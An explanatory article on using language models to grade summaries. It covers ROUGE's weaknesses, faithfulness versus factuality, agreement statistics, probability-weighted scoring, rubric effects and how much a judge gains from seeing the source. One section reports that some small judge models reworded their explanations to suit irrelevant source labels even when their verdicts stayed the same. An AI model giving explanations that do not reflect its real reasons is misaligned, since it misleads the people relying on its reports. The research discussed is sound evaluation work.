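# Language-model judges for summaries and other writing that has no reference answer

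## Why a summary has no answer key

A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, prompted to grade or check a text, usually one written by another model. Developers use judges to compare versions of a system, and auditors use them to look for errors. Much of their appeal is that they save human labour. In *ROUGE*, Lin (2004) estimated that even a simple human evaluation on the scale of the 2003 Document Understanding Conference, a summarisation contest, would take more than 3,000 hours.

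For some tasks nobody needs a judge. A sum has one answer, and a few lines of code can compare a model's output with it. Summaries, essays and research reports are harder to mark, because many good ones are possible and they need not resemble each other. A short invented news item shows the difficulty:

> Harwick town council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close the Mill Street swimming pool in September. The council said it was closing the pool because it cannot afford £2.1 million of roof repairs. About 300 residents protested outside the meeting. The council will run free buses to the pool in Denby, nine miles away, until 2028.

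Three competent editors could boil this down to three different sentences:

- **A:** The council voted to close the Mill Street pool because it cannot afford roof repairs.
- **B:** Residents protested as Harwick decided to shut a swimming pool.
- **C:** Harwick swimmers will get free buses to Denby after their local pool shuts in September.

All three summaries are accurate, and which is best depends on the reader. A gives the decision and the reason for it, B covers the politics, and C gives the part that matters to someone who swims on Thursdays.

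### Counting shared words

The traditional way to score a summary automatically is to count the words it shares with a reference answer, which is an approved summary of the same article, normally written by a person. The best-known score of this kind is ROUGE, which in its simplest form divides the number of shared words by the number of words in the reference. If A is the reference, B shares two of its 15 words, "to" and "pool", and so scores 2/15, or 0.13. C shares the same two words and gets the same score. Using B or C as the reference instead hardly helps, because neither of the other two sentences then scores above 0.3.

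The false summary "The council voted to keep the Mill Street pool because it can afford roof repairs" shares 13 of A's 15 words and scores 0.87.

Matching longer sequences of words does not solve this. Lin gives the example of a reference that reads "police killed the gunman". If the score counts pairs of neighbouring words, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same score, since each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. A variant that looks for the longest run of words in the same order, allowing gaps, does score the correct sentence higher, at 0.75 to 0.5.

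ROUGE is meant to rank systems over many documents, where the accidents of wording that make it unreliable on one sentence might cancel out. Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *References Matter*. One of their datasets has eleven human-written summaries for each of 100 news articles. They drew one summary per article at random as the reference, ranked 20 systems by their scores, and repeated the draw 100 times. They then compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. For the main ROUGE variants, the average correlation was between 0.5 and 0.63, and some pairs of rankings correlated negatively. Two research groups with equally good references could therefore disagree about which systems are better.

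The instability depends on the dataset and the metric. ROUGE-1 rankings barely moved on a dataset of summaries no longer than 75 characters, and BLEURT, a score from a small model trained on human ratings, averaged 0.86 on the news articles. Using more references also helps, but the version of ROUGE that keeps the best match needed five to ten of them to become as steady as a meaning-based score with one, and few datasets have that many. Casola and colleagues also scored the human summaries of the news articles against each other. These summaries averaged about 28 out of 100 on the longest-run variant of ROUGE, so even a good summary is likely to score low. ROUGE nonetheless appeared in 79% of the summarisation papers they surveyed from three conferences in 2023 and 2024.

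### Reference, source and world

A reader can check a summary against three things: a reference answer, the source it is supposed to be true to (here, the Harwick article), and the world. People often confuse these, partly because "reference" sounds as if it might mean the source.

A text is faithful if its source supports everything it says, and factual if what it says is true, whether or not the source supports it. A summary can be either one without the other. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a BBC article on Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The journalist's one-sentence summary correctly placed the election in 2016, but the article never gives the year, so the summary is true but unfaithful. Now suppose that Denby is six miles from Harwick and the reporter wrote nine by mistake.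 A summary that repeats "nine miles" is faithful but false, and checking it against the article won't reveal the mistake.

Human-written summaries often add true information that is missing from the source. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators compare 500 BBC articles with their published one-sentence summaries, and in 76.9% of the summaries all three marked at least one word as unsupported by the article. The dataset's builders had used each article's opening sentence as its summary, and journalists put information there that they do not repeat in the rest of the article. As a result, most of the reference summaries in this widely used dataset were unfaithful to their sources.

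Maynez and colleagues found no consensus on whether a summary should be allowed such additions. They favoured allowing them when they are true, because good summarisers draw on what they know. But in their data, more than 90% of the material that the models of the time added from outside the article was wrong. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice still affects how human summaries compare with those written by models. On a set of science news, where the instructions invited writers to explain technical terms, human summaries scored below the average of five current models when only the source counted as evidence. Their scores recovered when the checkers could consult outside knowledge. A report of "hallucinations" is therefore incomplete unless it says whether summaries were checked against the source alone or also against outside knowledge.

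### What people rate, and how far they agree

Most human evaluations of summaries use four criteria. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, define them this way:

- **Coherence** is the quality of the sentences taken together: whether they build into an organised account or just pile up.
- **Consistency** is factual agreement with the source, in other words faithfulness.
- **Fluency** is the quality of the individual sentences, including grammar and formatting.
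- **Relevance** is the selection of important content, with a penalty for redundancy and padding.

Relevance overlaps with coverage, which is the share of the source's important content that a summary keeps. But a long summary can have excellent coverage and still lose marks for relevance.

The SummEval dataset contains 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 systems from 2017 to 2019 from the same 100 news articles. Five crowd workers and three experts scored every summary from 1 to 5 on each of these criteria. Researchers still use the scores to test automatic metrics. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues, 2024) is one of the papers that run a language-model judge on the summaries.

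The dataset's human scores are less reliable than its use as a benchmark suggests. Averaged within each group, the expert and crowd scores had a correlation close to zero. One summary reports that an incident "was caught on a manhole cover" (the soldier in the story had slipped on one). Experts gave it 2.0 for consistency, while the crowd gave it 3.4 for both consistency and fluency. The experts' initial agreement with each other was also modest, at 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A second round raised this to 0.71, but the experts could see each other's scores as they revisited their largest disagreements, so some of the gain may be conformity. They still differed most on coherence and relevance.

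The dataset's original reference summaries did badly, averaging 3.26 for coherence against 4.18 for BART, one of the better systems, partly because many were bullet points that the dataset's builders had run together. Links and teasers for other articles also lowered their scores for consistency and relevance. Most systems averaged above 4.8 out of 5 for consistency, since many largely copied sentences from the article. That leaves few factual errors for a judge to find.

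### Which questions have a right answer

The correctness of a summary is partly unknowable. The Harwick article doesn't settle whether the protest matters more than the buses, and summarisers of real documents also differ in what they include. *Not Worth Mentioning?* (Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine, 2026) examines 32 English texts, from court transcripts to travel guides, each with five human summaries, and traces which of about 3,800 statements made it into each summary. Most statements appeared in none. Among those that did appear, the largest group turned up in only one of the five summaries, even though guidelines told the summarisers to stay close to the text, which should have made their summaries more alike.

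Models are fairly consistent about what they include in a summary, but that does not make their choices right. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models for summaries of between 10 and 200 words and recorded which content they kept as the limit shrank. Each model chose much the same content from one run to the next, but these choices correlated only weakly with experts' ratings of what was important. They also didn't match the ratings the models gave when asked directly. A judge that marks a summary down for missing "the key point" is therefore applying a preference, which may be sensible, and somebody should decide whose preference it applies.

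Careful readers can also disagree about style, but they should usually agree on whether the source supports a claim. If a summary gives a vote as 7 to 4, they can check the article for that count, so this is the part of the job where a judge can be plainly wrong.

Whether a summary is faithful to its document can depend on how much the reader already knows. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, sorted 2,044 sentences from model summaries into finer classes than right and wrong. A sentence is supported if it follows from the document, contradicting if the document implies its opposite, and fabricated if it doesn't follow even with outside knowledge. It is "out-dependent" if it follows only with outside knowledge. For example, an article says that Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary says that he won the Masters golf tournament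 six times. Only a reader who knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket would call that supported. On average across models, about 9% of sentences were out-dependent, whereas about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were clearly unfaithful. Borderline cases are therefore common enough to change a reported error rate considerably, unless whoever sets the task specifies how much background knowledge a summary may assume.

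### Counting a judge's mistakes

When there is a right answer, a researcher can test a judge on items that people have already labeled and count how often it is right. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for two judges that looked for rule violations in 1,000 items, 83 of which were faulty. The same arithmetic applies if "faulty" means "contains an unsupported claim".

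| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items flagged | 63 | 47 |
| Faulty items missed | 20 | 36 |
| Sound items wrongly flagged | 133 | 69 |
| Sound items left alone | 784 | 848 |
| Recall | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| False-positive rate | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Recall is the share of faulty items that the judge flags, which is 63 of 83 for Judge 1. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags, here 133 of 917. Plain accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. It is a poor measure when faults are rare, because a judge that never flagged anything would score 0.92 on these items, more than either judge. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging recall with the share of sound items that the judge does not flag. A judge that flags nothing then scores 0.5,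 the same as a coin toss.

Collot and colleagues argue that balanced accuracy is the right measure of a judge for anyone who wants to compare systems. They reason that if a fraction *x* of a system's outputs is faulty, the judge will flag a fraction equal to recall × *x* + false-positive rate × (1 − *x*). The reported difference between two systems is therefore the true difference multiplied by (recall − false-positive rate). That multiplier is 0.61 for Judge 1 and 0.49 for Judge 2, so Judge 1 shrinks the difference less. But Judge 1 is not necessarily better for other uses. It flags 19.6% of items when 8.3% are faulty, and an editor checking its flags would find that two in three are false alarms.

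Cohen's kappa, in the table's last row, measures agreement between two sets of labels, corrected for chance. It is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed share of matching labels and *c* is the share that would match by chance. In the study by Zeldes and colleagues, two annotators gave the same label to 93% of statements, but kappa was only 0.65. About 90% of the statements were in no summary, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would have agreed about 82% of the time. Kappa suits cases where neither labeller is the authority, such as two annotators who differ over importance. It is less suited to testing a judge against known answers because, as Collot and colleagues point out, it depends on how common faults are and can fall towards zero when they are rare, even if the judge detects them well. Judge 2 has the higher kappa in the table.

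All of these figures take the human labels as the truth. Under the usual rule for faithfulness, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators who give a single verdict on a whole summary do not apply this rule. They had five language models check summaries sentence by sentence, then compared how well the worst sentence and the average across sentences matched the human verdicts. The average matched better for all five models on two of four benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. An annotator then reread 78 sentences that every model had flagged in summaries humans had labeled "faithful", and found that 61 were unsupported. When a judge catches the one unsupported sentence in such a summary, the table counts it as a false alarm.

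## How a judge turns a text into a score

The simplest way to use a judge is to show it one text and ask for a number. (The main alternative, pairwise comparison, is to show it two texts and ask which is better.) Everything the judge needs goes into a single prompt. The one below is a shortened version of a prompt that Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) used in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, adapted to the Harwick article:

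> You will see a news article and a summary of it. Rate the summary for consistency.
>
> **Criterion:** Consistency (1 to 5), meaning that the article supports everything in the summary.
>
> **Rubric:** 5: the article supports every claim. 4: one slight imprecision. 3: one clear distortion or unsupported claim. 2: several of these. 1: errors throughout, or claims that contradict the article.
>
> **Steps:** Note the main facts in the article. Compare the summary with them. Choose a score.
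>
> **Article:** Harwick town council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close the Mill Street swimming pool...
>
> **Summary:** The council will close the Mill Street pool in September and run free buses to Denby until 2030.
>
> **Consistency (score only):**

The judge replies with one digit, which a program can store without interpreting any prose. To grade another summary, the developer replaces the article and summary in the prompt and sends it again.

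The summary could earn a 3 or a 1. It gives 2030 as the year the buses stop, while the article gives 2028. This is one clear distortion, which earns a 3, but it also contradicts the article, which earns a 1. The full-length rubric has the same overlap, so two careful people could defend different scores.

To score a different criterion, the developer changes the definition and rubric. Haldar and colleagues also left out the article when they asked about fluency, because fluency concerns only the summary's own sentences. They used a separate call for each criterion, which costs more but prevents one score from influencing another. When a model gives several scores in one reply, it generates each with the earlier ones in its context, and the later scores tend to be close to the first. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*,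 had GPT-4 give all four SummEval scores in one reply. Its consistency and coherence scores had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for the human raters.

### From probabilities to a score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each one, it computes a probability for every possible next token. After the prompt above, nearly all of the probability should fall on the digits 1 to 5.

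A program that records only the digit in the reply throws most of this away. G-Eval, a method that Yang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses all five probabilities. It multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a judge puts 0.2 on a score of 3, 0.5 on 4 and 0.3 on 5:

0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1

Suppose the probabilities for a second summary are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.45, which gives a weighted score of 4.4. The most likely digit is 4 for both summaries, so a judge that reported only that digit would give them the same score.

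The weighted score is also repeatable, since it involves no random choice. But it treats the step from 3 to 4 as the same size as the step from 4 to 5, which a rubric may not justify. And if the model writes out its reasoning before the score, the probabilities depend on that reasoning, so the weighted score reflects only one of many lines of reasoning the model could have written.

The bigger obstacle is that companies don't always reveal the probabilities. Stureborg and colleagues could not get them for OpenAI's best models, so they asked for each score ten times and took the average. This raised GPT-4's average rank correlation with the experts from 0.34 to 0.40 on a scale of 1 to 5, but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.39 on a scale of 1 to 10, so a single score on the wider scale did better than either average. They also rebuilt the original G-Eval, in which the model writes its own evaluation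 steps, and found that these steps led to more replies with no usable score.

### Unstable and bunched scores

A setting called temperature partly determines how much a judge's score varies between runs. At 0, the program always picks the most likely token, so the first summary above gets a 4 every time. At 1, it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the same summary gets a 4 in half of runs and a 3 in a fifth. Values in between favour the more likely tokens more strongly than 1 does, so at 0.7 the summary would get a 4 about 57% of the time.

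*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation in 12 judges at a temperature of 0.7. Each judge scored chatbot replies to 5,000 prompts, ten times per reply. The most consistent judges gave their own most common score 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time. One of the least consistent was Prometheus-v2, a small model trained specifically to grade text.

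The scores also clustered near the top of the scale. The dataset pairs a preferred reply with a rejected one, and on a scale of 1 to 10 some judges gave even the rejected replies an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most replies look good when a judge sees them alone. This produces many ties. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B gave the reply that GPT-4 preferred a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and an equal score in about 42.5%. InternLM2.5 20B gave equal scores in 69%.

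A wider scale breaks some ties, though not always in the right direction. With ten points instead of five, Llama's strict agreement with GPT-4 rose to 61.2%, but the share of pairs it scored in the wrong order also rose, from 7.4% to 11.7%. Very wide scales stop helping because judges use only part of the range. When Stureborg and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 100, the models mostly stayed between 70 and 100 and gave 90 or 95 far more often than 92.

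Girrbach and colleagues found that weighted scores picked the better of two replies, on average, at least as often as ordinary ten-point scores did, with gains of up to five percentage points. Another method is to ask the judge whether a reply is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. This was also competitive at picking the better reply, but the scores clustered near 0 and 1, so they tracked human ratings on a five-point scale less well.

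All 12 judges were open models with at most about 70 billion parameters, and today's best models may score more consistently. Developers can measure how much their own judge's scores vary by having it grade 50 texts ten times each. Random variation largely averages out when a developer compares two systems over thousands of texts. It matters much more when a developer uses the scores to pick the best of five drafts or to reject a single student's essay.

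### What 10,000 grades cost

Suppose a developer wants to grade 10,000 summaries of news articles. Assume that each article is 1,000 tokens long (roughly 750 words), each summary is 100 tokens, the instructions are 400 tokens, and the judge's reply, a score with a short explanation, is 200 tokens. Grading all the summaries on one criterion then uses 15 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. The table applies the prices for November 2026 listed in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* (Willison, 2026).

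| Judge | Price per million tokens, input / output | One criterion | Four criteria, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $200 | $800 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $50 | $200 |
| GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $2.50 | $10 |

OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists half-price processing for jobs sent in batches. It also still lists the 2023 version of GPT-4, at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. At those prices, scoring one criterion would cost $570.

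Reply length is the least certain part of this estimate. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and the customer pays for that reasoning as output. If each reply took 2,000 tokens instead of 200, the most expensive judges would cost $920 per criterion. Willison cautions against comparing models by price per token because two models may use very different numbers of tokens on the same problem.

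If a human rater takes six minutes to read an article and its summary and give all four scores, and earns $20 an hour, rating every summary once would take 1,000 hours and cost $20,000. Three ratings of each, matching the three experts in SummEval, would cost $60,000. Even if the time and wage were both half as large, a single rating of each summary would cost $5,000, compared with $800 for the most expensive judges in the table. A judge can also regrade everything the same day if the developer changes the summariser.

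A developer who first checks the judge against human ratings saves less. On the same assumptions, having three people rate 300 summaries would take 90 hours and cost $1,800, more than any bill in the table.

### Agreement with experts

Haldar and colleagues tested two open models as judges, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters. Both graded all 1,600 SummEval summaries on the dataset's four criteria. The prompts combined the definitions given to the human experts with a five-level rubric that Haldar and colleagues wrote themselves. They computed weighted scores as in G-Eval, rounded them to whole numbers and compared them with the median of the three expert ratings.

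The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance). The judges' figures come from 320 summaries that Haldar and colleagues set aside for testing. The last column shows the average agreement between each of the three experts and the median of the other two, calculated on the full dataset.

| Criterion | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | One expert against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
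| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | −0.11 | 0.57 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

On relevance, both judges agreed with the experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. The comparison slightly favors the judges, because a median of three ratings is less noisy than a median of two and so easier to match. The result still suggests little room for improvement on relevance, at least with these labels. On consistency, where a right answer usually exists, both judges did worse than a human expert.

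The judges agreed with the experts far more closely than SummEval's crowd workers did. The crowd workers' alpha with the experts was close to zero on coherence and relevance and −0.35 on consistency. A developer who can't afford experts may therefore get better scores from a judge than from cheap human raters.

On fluency, both judges agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. The experts gave 86% of the summaries a 5, so a judge that always answered 5 would have matched them on 86%. Gemma matched the experts on 13% of summaries and Qwen on 25%, and when the judges differed from the experts, they usually gave lower scores.

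Haldar and colleagues think their own rubric may be part of the cause. It penalises formatting problems, and the SummEval summaries are entirely in lower case, with stray spaces around the punctuation. One begins "paul merson was brought on" and later mentions "his team 's 0-0 draw". The prompt also told the judges to check for capitalisation errors. The experts' definition mentioned capitalisation too, but they seem not to have marked the summaries down for it.

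If so, the judges were following the instructions more literally than the experts did. Their rankings fit this explanation. Before rounding, the judges' fluency scores had a modest positive rank correlation with the experts' (0.25 for Gemma and 0.30 for Qwen), so the judges tended to rank the more fluent summaries higher. The judges and experts mainly disagreed about where on the scale a typical summary belongs. A developer who only wanted to rank summaries might hardly notice this disagreement, but one who rejected everything below 4 would discard many summaries that the experts considered perfect.

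### Reading the score from inside the model

Haldar and colleagues also asked whether the judges had the information needed to agree with the experts but failed to use it in their scores. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded the activations in a late layer of each model at the last token of the prompt, just before the score. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, to express each list as a small number of active "features" from a dictionary of many thousands.

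For each criterion, only 42 to 87 features were noticeably more active on summaries the experts had rated highly or on ones they had rated poorly. Haldar and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each criterion on 1,280 summaries to predict the expert rating from these features, then tested it on the other 320.

| Criterion | Gemma 3: stated score | Gemma 3: classifier | Qwen 3.5: stated score | Qwen 3.5: classifier |
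|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The classifiers agreed with the experts more closely than the stated scores did in seven of the eight cases, the exception being Gemma on consistency. Both gains on relevance were small enough to be noise.

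This comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifiers had learned from expert ratings and the judges had not. Haldar and colleagues therefore trained a second set of classifiers on the same ratings, but gave them only the judge's probabilities for the five scores. On fluency, this raised agreement to 0.38 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen, which means that most of the failure came from not having learned how the experts used the scale. The classifiers that used the activations still did better, so some useful information never reached the score. On the other three criteria, retraining on the probabilities lowered agreement more often than it raised it.

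The activation results have limits. Summaries of the same article or from the same system could appear in both the training and test data, which might have helped the classifiers. The SummEval summaries also contain cruder errors than current models make. Even if a classifier can predict ratings from some features, the judge may not use those features when it produces a score. Haldar and colleagues offer the method as a way to diagnose a judge, not to replace its score. The method requires access to the model's activations, which the companies behind GPT and Claude don't give their customers.

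*Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) tests cause and effect more directly. Vasava and Jiang studied Themis and Prometheus, two small models trained to grade text, by planting errors such as swapped names, wrong numbers and bad spelling in clean summaries. They then ran each judge on the faulty version while replacing some of its activations with those from the clean version, to see which replacements restored the original rating. In the early layers, the replacements mattered at the altered words. Around the middle of the network, the effect moved to the end of the prompt, and the rating formed in the last quarter of the layers.

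So a rating can drop because of a specific error and not just a vague impression of quality. The judges also lowered their ratings more for some errors than for others. Themis typically gave a 2 for a swapped name and a 4 for a wrong verb tense. But Vasava and Jiang kept only pairs in which the planted error changed the rating, so their account covers the errors that a judge reacts to and does not explain why it misses others.

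### Whether detailed rubrics help

Giving a judge a careful rubric instead of a vague instruction often improves its scoring only slightly. In *Evaluating the Evaluator* (AAAI 2025), Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues compared three levels of prompt detail on eight datasets with 34 criteria in total. The shortest prompt was only an instruction to rate quality from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The next added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality". The longest also defined the criterion and described each score, so that a story "full of absurd things" would get a 1.

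The best judge that Murugadoss and colleagues tested was GPT-4 Turbo. Its average correlation with human scores was 0.414 with the shortest prompt, 0.468 with a prompt that named the criterion and 0.469 with the full rubric, so nearly all the gain came from naming the criterion. Some smaller models gained more from the rubric, such as Llama 3 8B, which rose from 0.294 to 0.352, but Phi-3 Medium got worse. Overall, the researchers put the benefit of more detailed instructions at 4% at most.

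Rubrics were more useful for unusual criteria. On one set of stories, with criteria such as logicality, the judges' average correlation rose from 0.27 when the prompt gave only the criterion's name to 0.34 when it gave the full rubric. On SummEval, which uses criteria such as fluency and coherence, it rose only from 0.37 to 0.38. Models have presumably seen plenty of discussion of these in training, so a definition adds little.

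Murugadoss and colleagues also scored texts without a prompt, by measuring how predictable each text was to the model. On SummEval, this measure had a correlation of 0.41 with the human scores, slightly higher than the average for any of the prompted judges. A decent correlation with human scores of writing quality is therefore weak evidence that a judge has applied the rubric, since predictability alone can produce one.

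These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may follow a detailed rubric more closely, which would make its wording matter more, whether it helps or hurts. The fluency scores in Haldar and colleagues' experiment may reflect a judge applying a line about capitalisation that the human raters ignored. A rubric is most likely to be worth the effort where people would otherwise disagree about the task itself, such as whether a summary may include background knowledge or whether one wrong date deserves a 3 or a 1.

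### What a written explanation is worth

Many prompts call for the judge to explain its score. The explanation could make the score more accurate or help a person understand it, but it won't necessarily do both.

When a judge writes both an explanation and a score, their order matters. A model writes from left to right, so the explanation can influence the score only if it comes first. Stureborg and colleagues found that reasoning first did not help the models of 2023. A score given without reasoning at temperature 0 beat the best results they could get from replies that reasoned first, even when they averaged ten of those replies. Those models had no special training in reasoning, so the finding may not hold for current ones.

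In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether judges' explanations change for reasons unrelated to the texts. They asked five small open models which of two summaries was better. In most tests, the same model had written both summaries as paraphrases of the same content. They then added labels saying that one came from a language model and the other from an older type of program. Sometimes they swapped the labels or used an impressive-looking but meaningless badge.

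The judges' explanations changed even when their verdicts stayed the same. Two of the five judges, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, often worded their explanations to suit the label. By an automatic measure, about 43% of Mistral's explanations matched the label. The meaningless badge affected these models about as much as the real labels did.

The reported amount of rewriting is harder to believe. Tapwal and colleagues report a distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between the explanations with and without labels, where 0 is identical and 1 is as different as possible. By their formula, two unrelated texts would score around 0.5. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should not be further apart than that, so the figure probably reflects the measure more than the judges. The study also has no confidence intervals.

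Tapwal and colleagues had judges first write notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that supported them, and then score the summaries using only those notes. To test this, they showed the judges swapped labels, took a verdict and then revealed the true labels. The judges changed their verdicts 76–85% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 5–22% of the time with the notes. With the notes, their explanations also changed less when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text.

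Simply telling the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency did not have this effect. In the padding test, this instruction led to more rewriting than the ordinary prompt did.

Some of the steadiness comes from ties. With an ordinary prompt, the judges almost never rated two equivalent summaries as equal, while with the notes they did so 82–94% of the time. A tie is the right answer for these pairs, but judges that give ties this often might also miss small real differences, and pairs with the same content can't be used to test for that.

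Notes with quotations are also easier for a reader to check, whether or not they caused the score. The comment that a summary is "mostly accurate" gives the reader little to check. If the judge quotes "until 2030" from the Harwick summary and "until 2028" from the article, anyone can confirm the mistake in a few seconds.

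## What a judge misses when it is not shown the source

A user asks a question-answering system for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system retrieves three passages and replies that the cost cannot be determined from them. The answer is wrong, though it sounds careful. One passage gives a cost of $100 to $300 per square foot, and potentially as much as $400 or $500.

The example comes from RAGTruth, a public dataset in which human annotators marked the errors in answers models wrote from retrieved passages. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave this answer to a judge three times without the passages, and each time it found no error. When they added the passages to the prompt, the judge flagged the answer and cited the price range.

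Nothing in the answer itself gives the mistake away. If the passages had been silent about cost, the same words would have been correct.

### One text, two possible sources

A more capable judge would have the same difficulty. The sentence "The council will run free buses to Denby until 2028" is faithful to the Harwick article, but it would be unfaithful to an otherwise identical article in which the buses run until 2030. A judge without the source receives the same input in both cases, so it has no basis for treating them differently, and any single verdict is wrong in one of them.

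Randomness in the judge's replies doesn't help either. Suppose that it flags the sentence with probability *f*. Since it can't tell the two cases apart, *f* is the same in both. Over many such pairs, its recall is *f* and its false-positive rate is also *f*, so its balanced accuracy is

(*f* + (1 − *f*)) / 2 = 0.5

A strict judge with an *f* of 0.9 catches nine errors in ten but also flags nine sound sentences in ten, while a lenient judge with an *f* of 0.1 flags only one in ten of each. Neither does better than a coin toss. A stricter prompt or a better model can change *f*, but that only trades one type of mistake for the other.

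The general form of this result is the data-processing inequality from information theory, which says that processing a signal cannot recover information the signal never carried. Kumar and colleagues cite it but take most of their framework from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Ashby showed that a regulator can succeed only in part if it senses only the outcome and not what disturbed it. The same limit applies to a judge that sees only the finished text.

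### What a judge can tell from the text alone

The calculation above assumes that the two versions of the article are equally likely, but background knowledge or a visible fault in the text often gives a judge reason to favour one of them.

A judge can detect without the source that a summary is wrong to place Paris in Italy. But when it relies on its own knowledge, it is checking factuality (whether the summary is true) rather than faithfulness (whether the source supports it). That knowledge is also most limited on the things people most want summarised, such as this week's news, a private contract or the minutes of a meeting.

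Knowledge can also mislead a judge. Kumar and colleagues tested one on HaluEval, a dataset that pairs correct answers with made-up ones. The judge did better when it saw an answer without the question, although they had expected it to do worse. With the question included, balanced accuracy fell from 0.790 to 0.645, and the share of correct answers wrongly flagged rose from 20% to 54%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to produce its own answer and compare the text with that. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is unproven.

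The 0.790 is itself suspicious, because a judge that sees neither the question nor the evidence shouldn't be able to tell right answers from wrong ones so often. The made-up answers in this dataset probably differ from the correct ones in style or length, and a judge can use those differences without checking anything. A good score without the source may therefore reflect how the test was built more than how well the judge works.

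Some errors are visible in the text itself. A summary might say that the pool closes in September and later that it closes in March, or garble a sentence so badly that no source could support it. Before scoring the judge, Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 categories of error from four datasets by how much of the evidence lay outside the text. The more evidence lay outside, the more showing the judge the source improved recall, with a rank correlation of 0.65. When all of the evidence lay outside, recall rose by an average of 21 percentage points.

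When all the evidence was in the text, adding the source lowered recall by an average of 10 points. The clearest reversals were in translations out of English, where the judge did 7 to 11 points worse with the source. Kumar and colleagues think the source drew the judge's attention to meaning and away from faults in the translated sentence. If those translations are excluded, the rank correlation drops to 0.58.

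Answers written from retrieved passages seldom contradict themselves. On RAGTruth, Kumar and colleagues gave a judge that could not see the source a tool for finding contradictions within an answer. False alarms fell by about two-thirds, but the judge also found only 30% of the marked errors, down from 65%. The errors contradicted the passages but were consistent with the rest of the answer.

### The same judge with and without the source

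To measure how much a judge gains from seeing the source, Kumar and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges, each with and without the source in the prompt. They kept the rest of the prompt and the scoring the same. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini.

The cleanest test used LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven datasets in which people have labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues took 100 claims from each dataset, half of them supported, and asked three judges for a verdict on each claim with and without the document. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Gemini, the cheapest of the three, scored highest with the document.

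The judge did better with the document on all eleven datasets. Without it, the judge flagged 43% of supported claims. Its balanced accuracy was about 0.575, which implies that it flagged about 58% of unsupported claims, so a flag was little help in telling whether a claim was supported. With the document, the judge flagged 15% of supported claims and about 74% of unsupported ones.

A better model did help on RAGTruth, but mainly when it was given the passages. In this test the judges had to quote the faulty text, and Kumar and colleagues scored them with the dataset's own method, which compares the quoted characters with those the annotators marked. The result is an F1 score from 0 to 1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged material that is wrong).

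| Judge | F1 without the passages | F1 with the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

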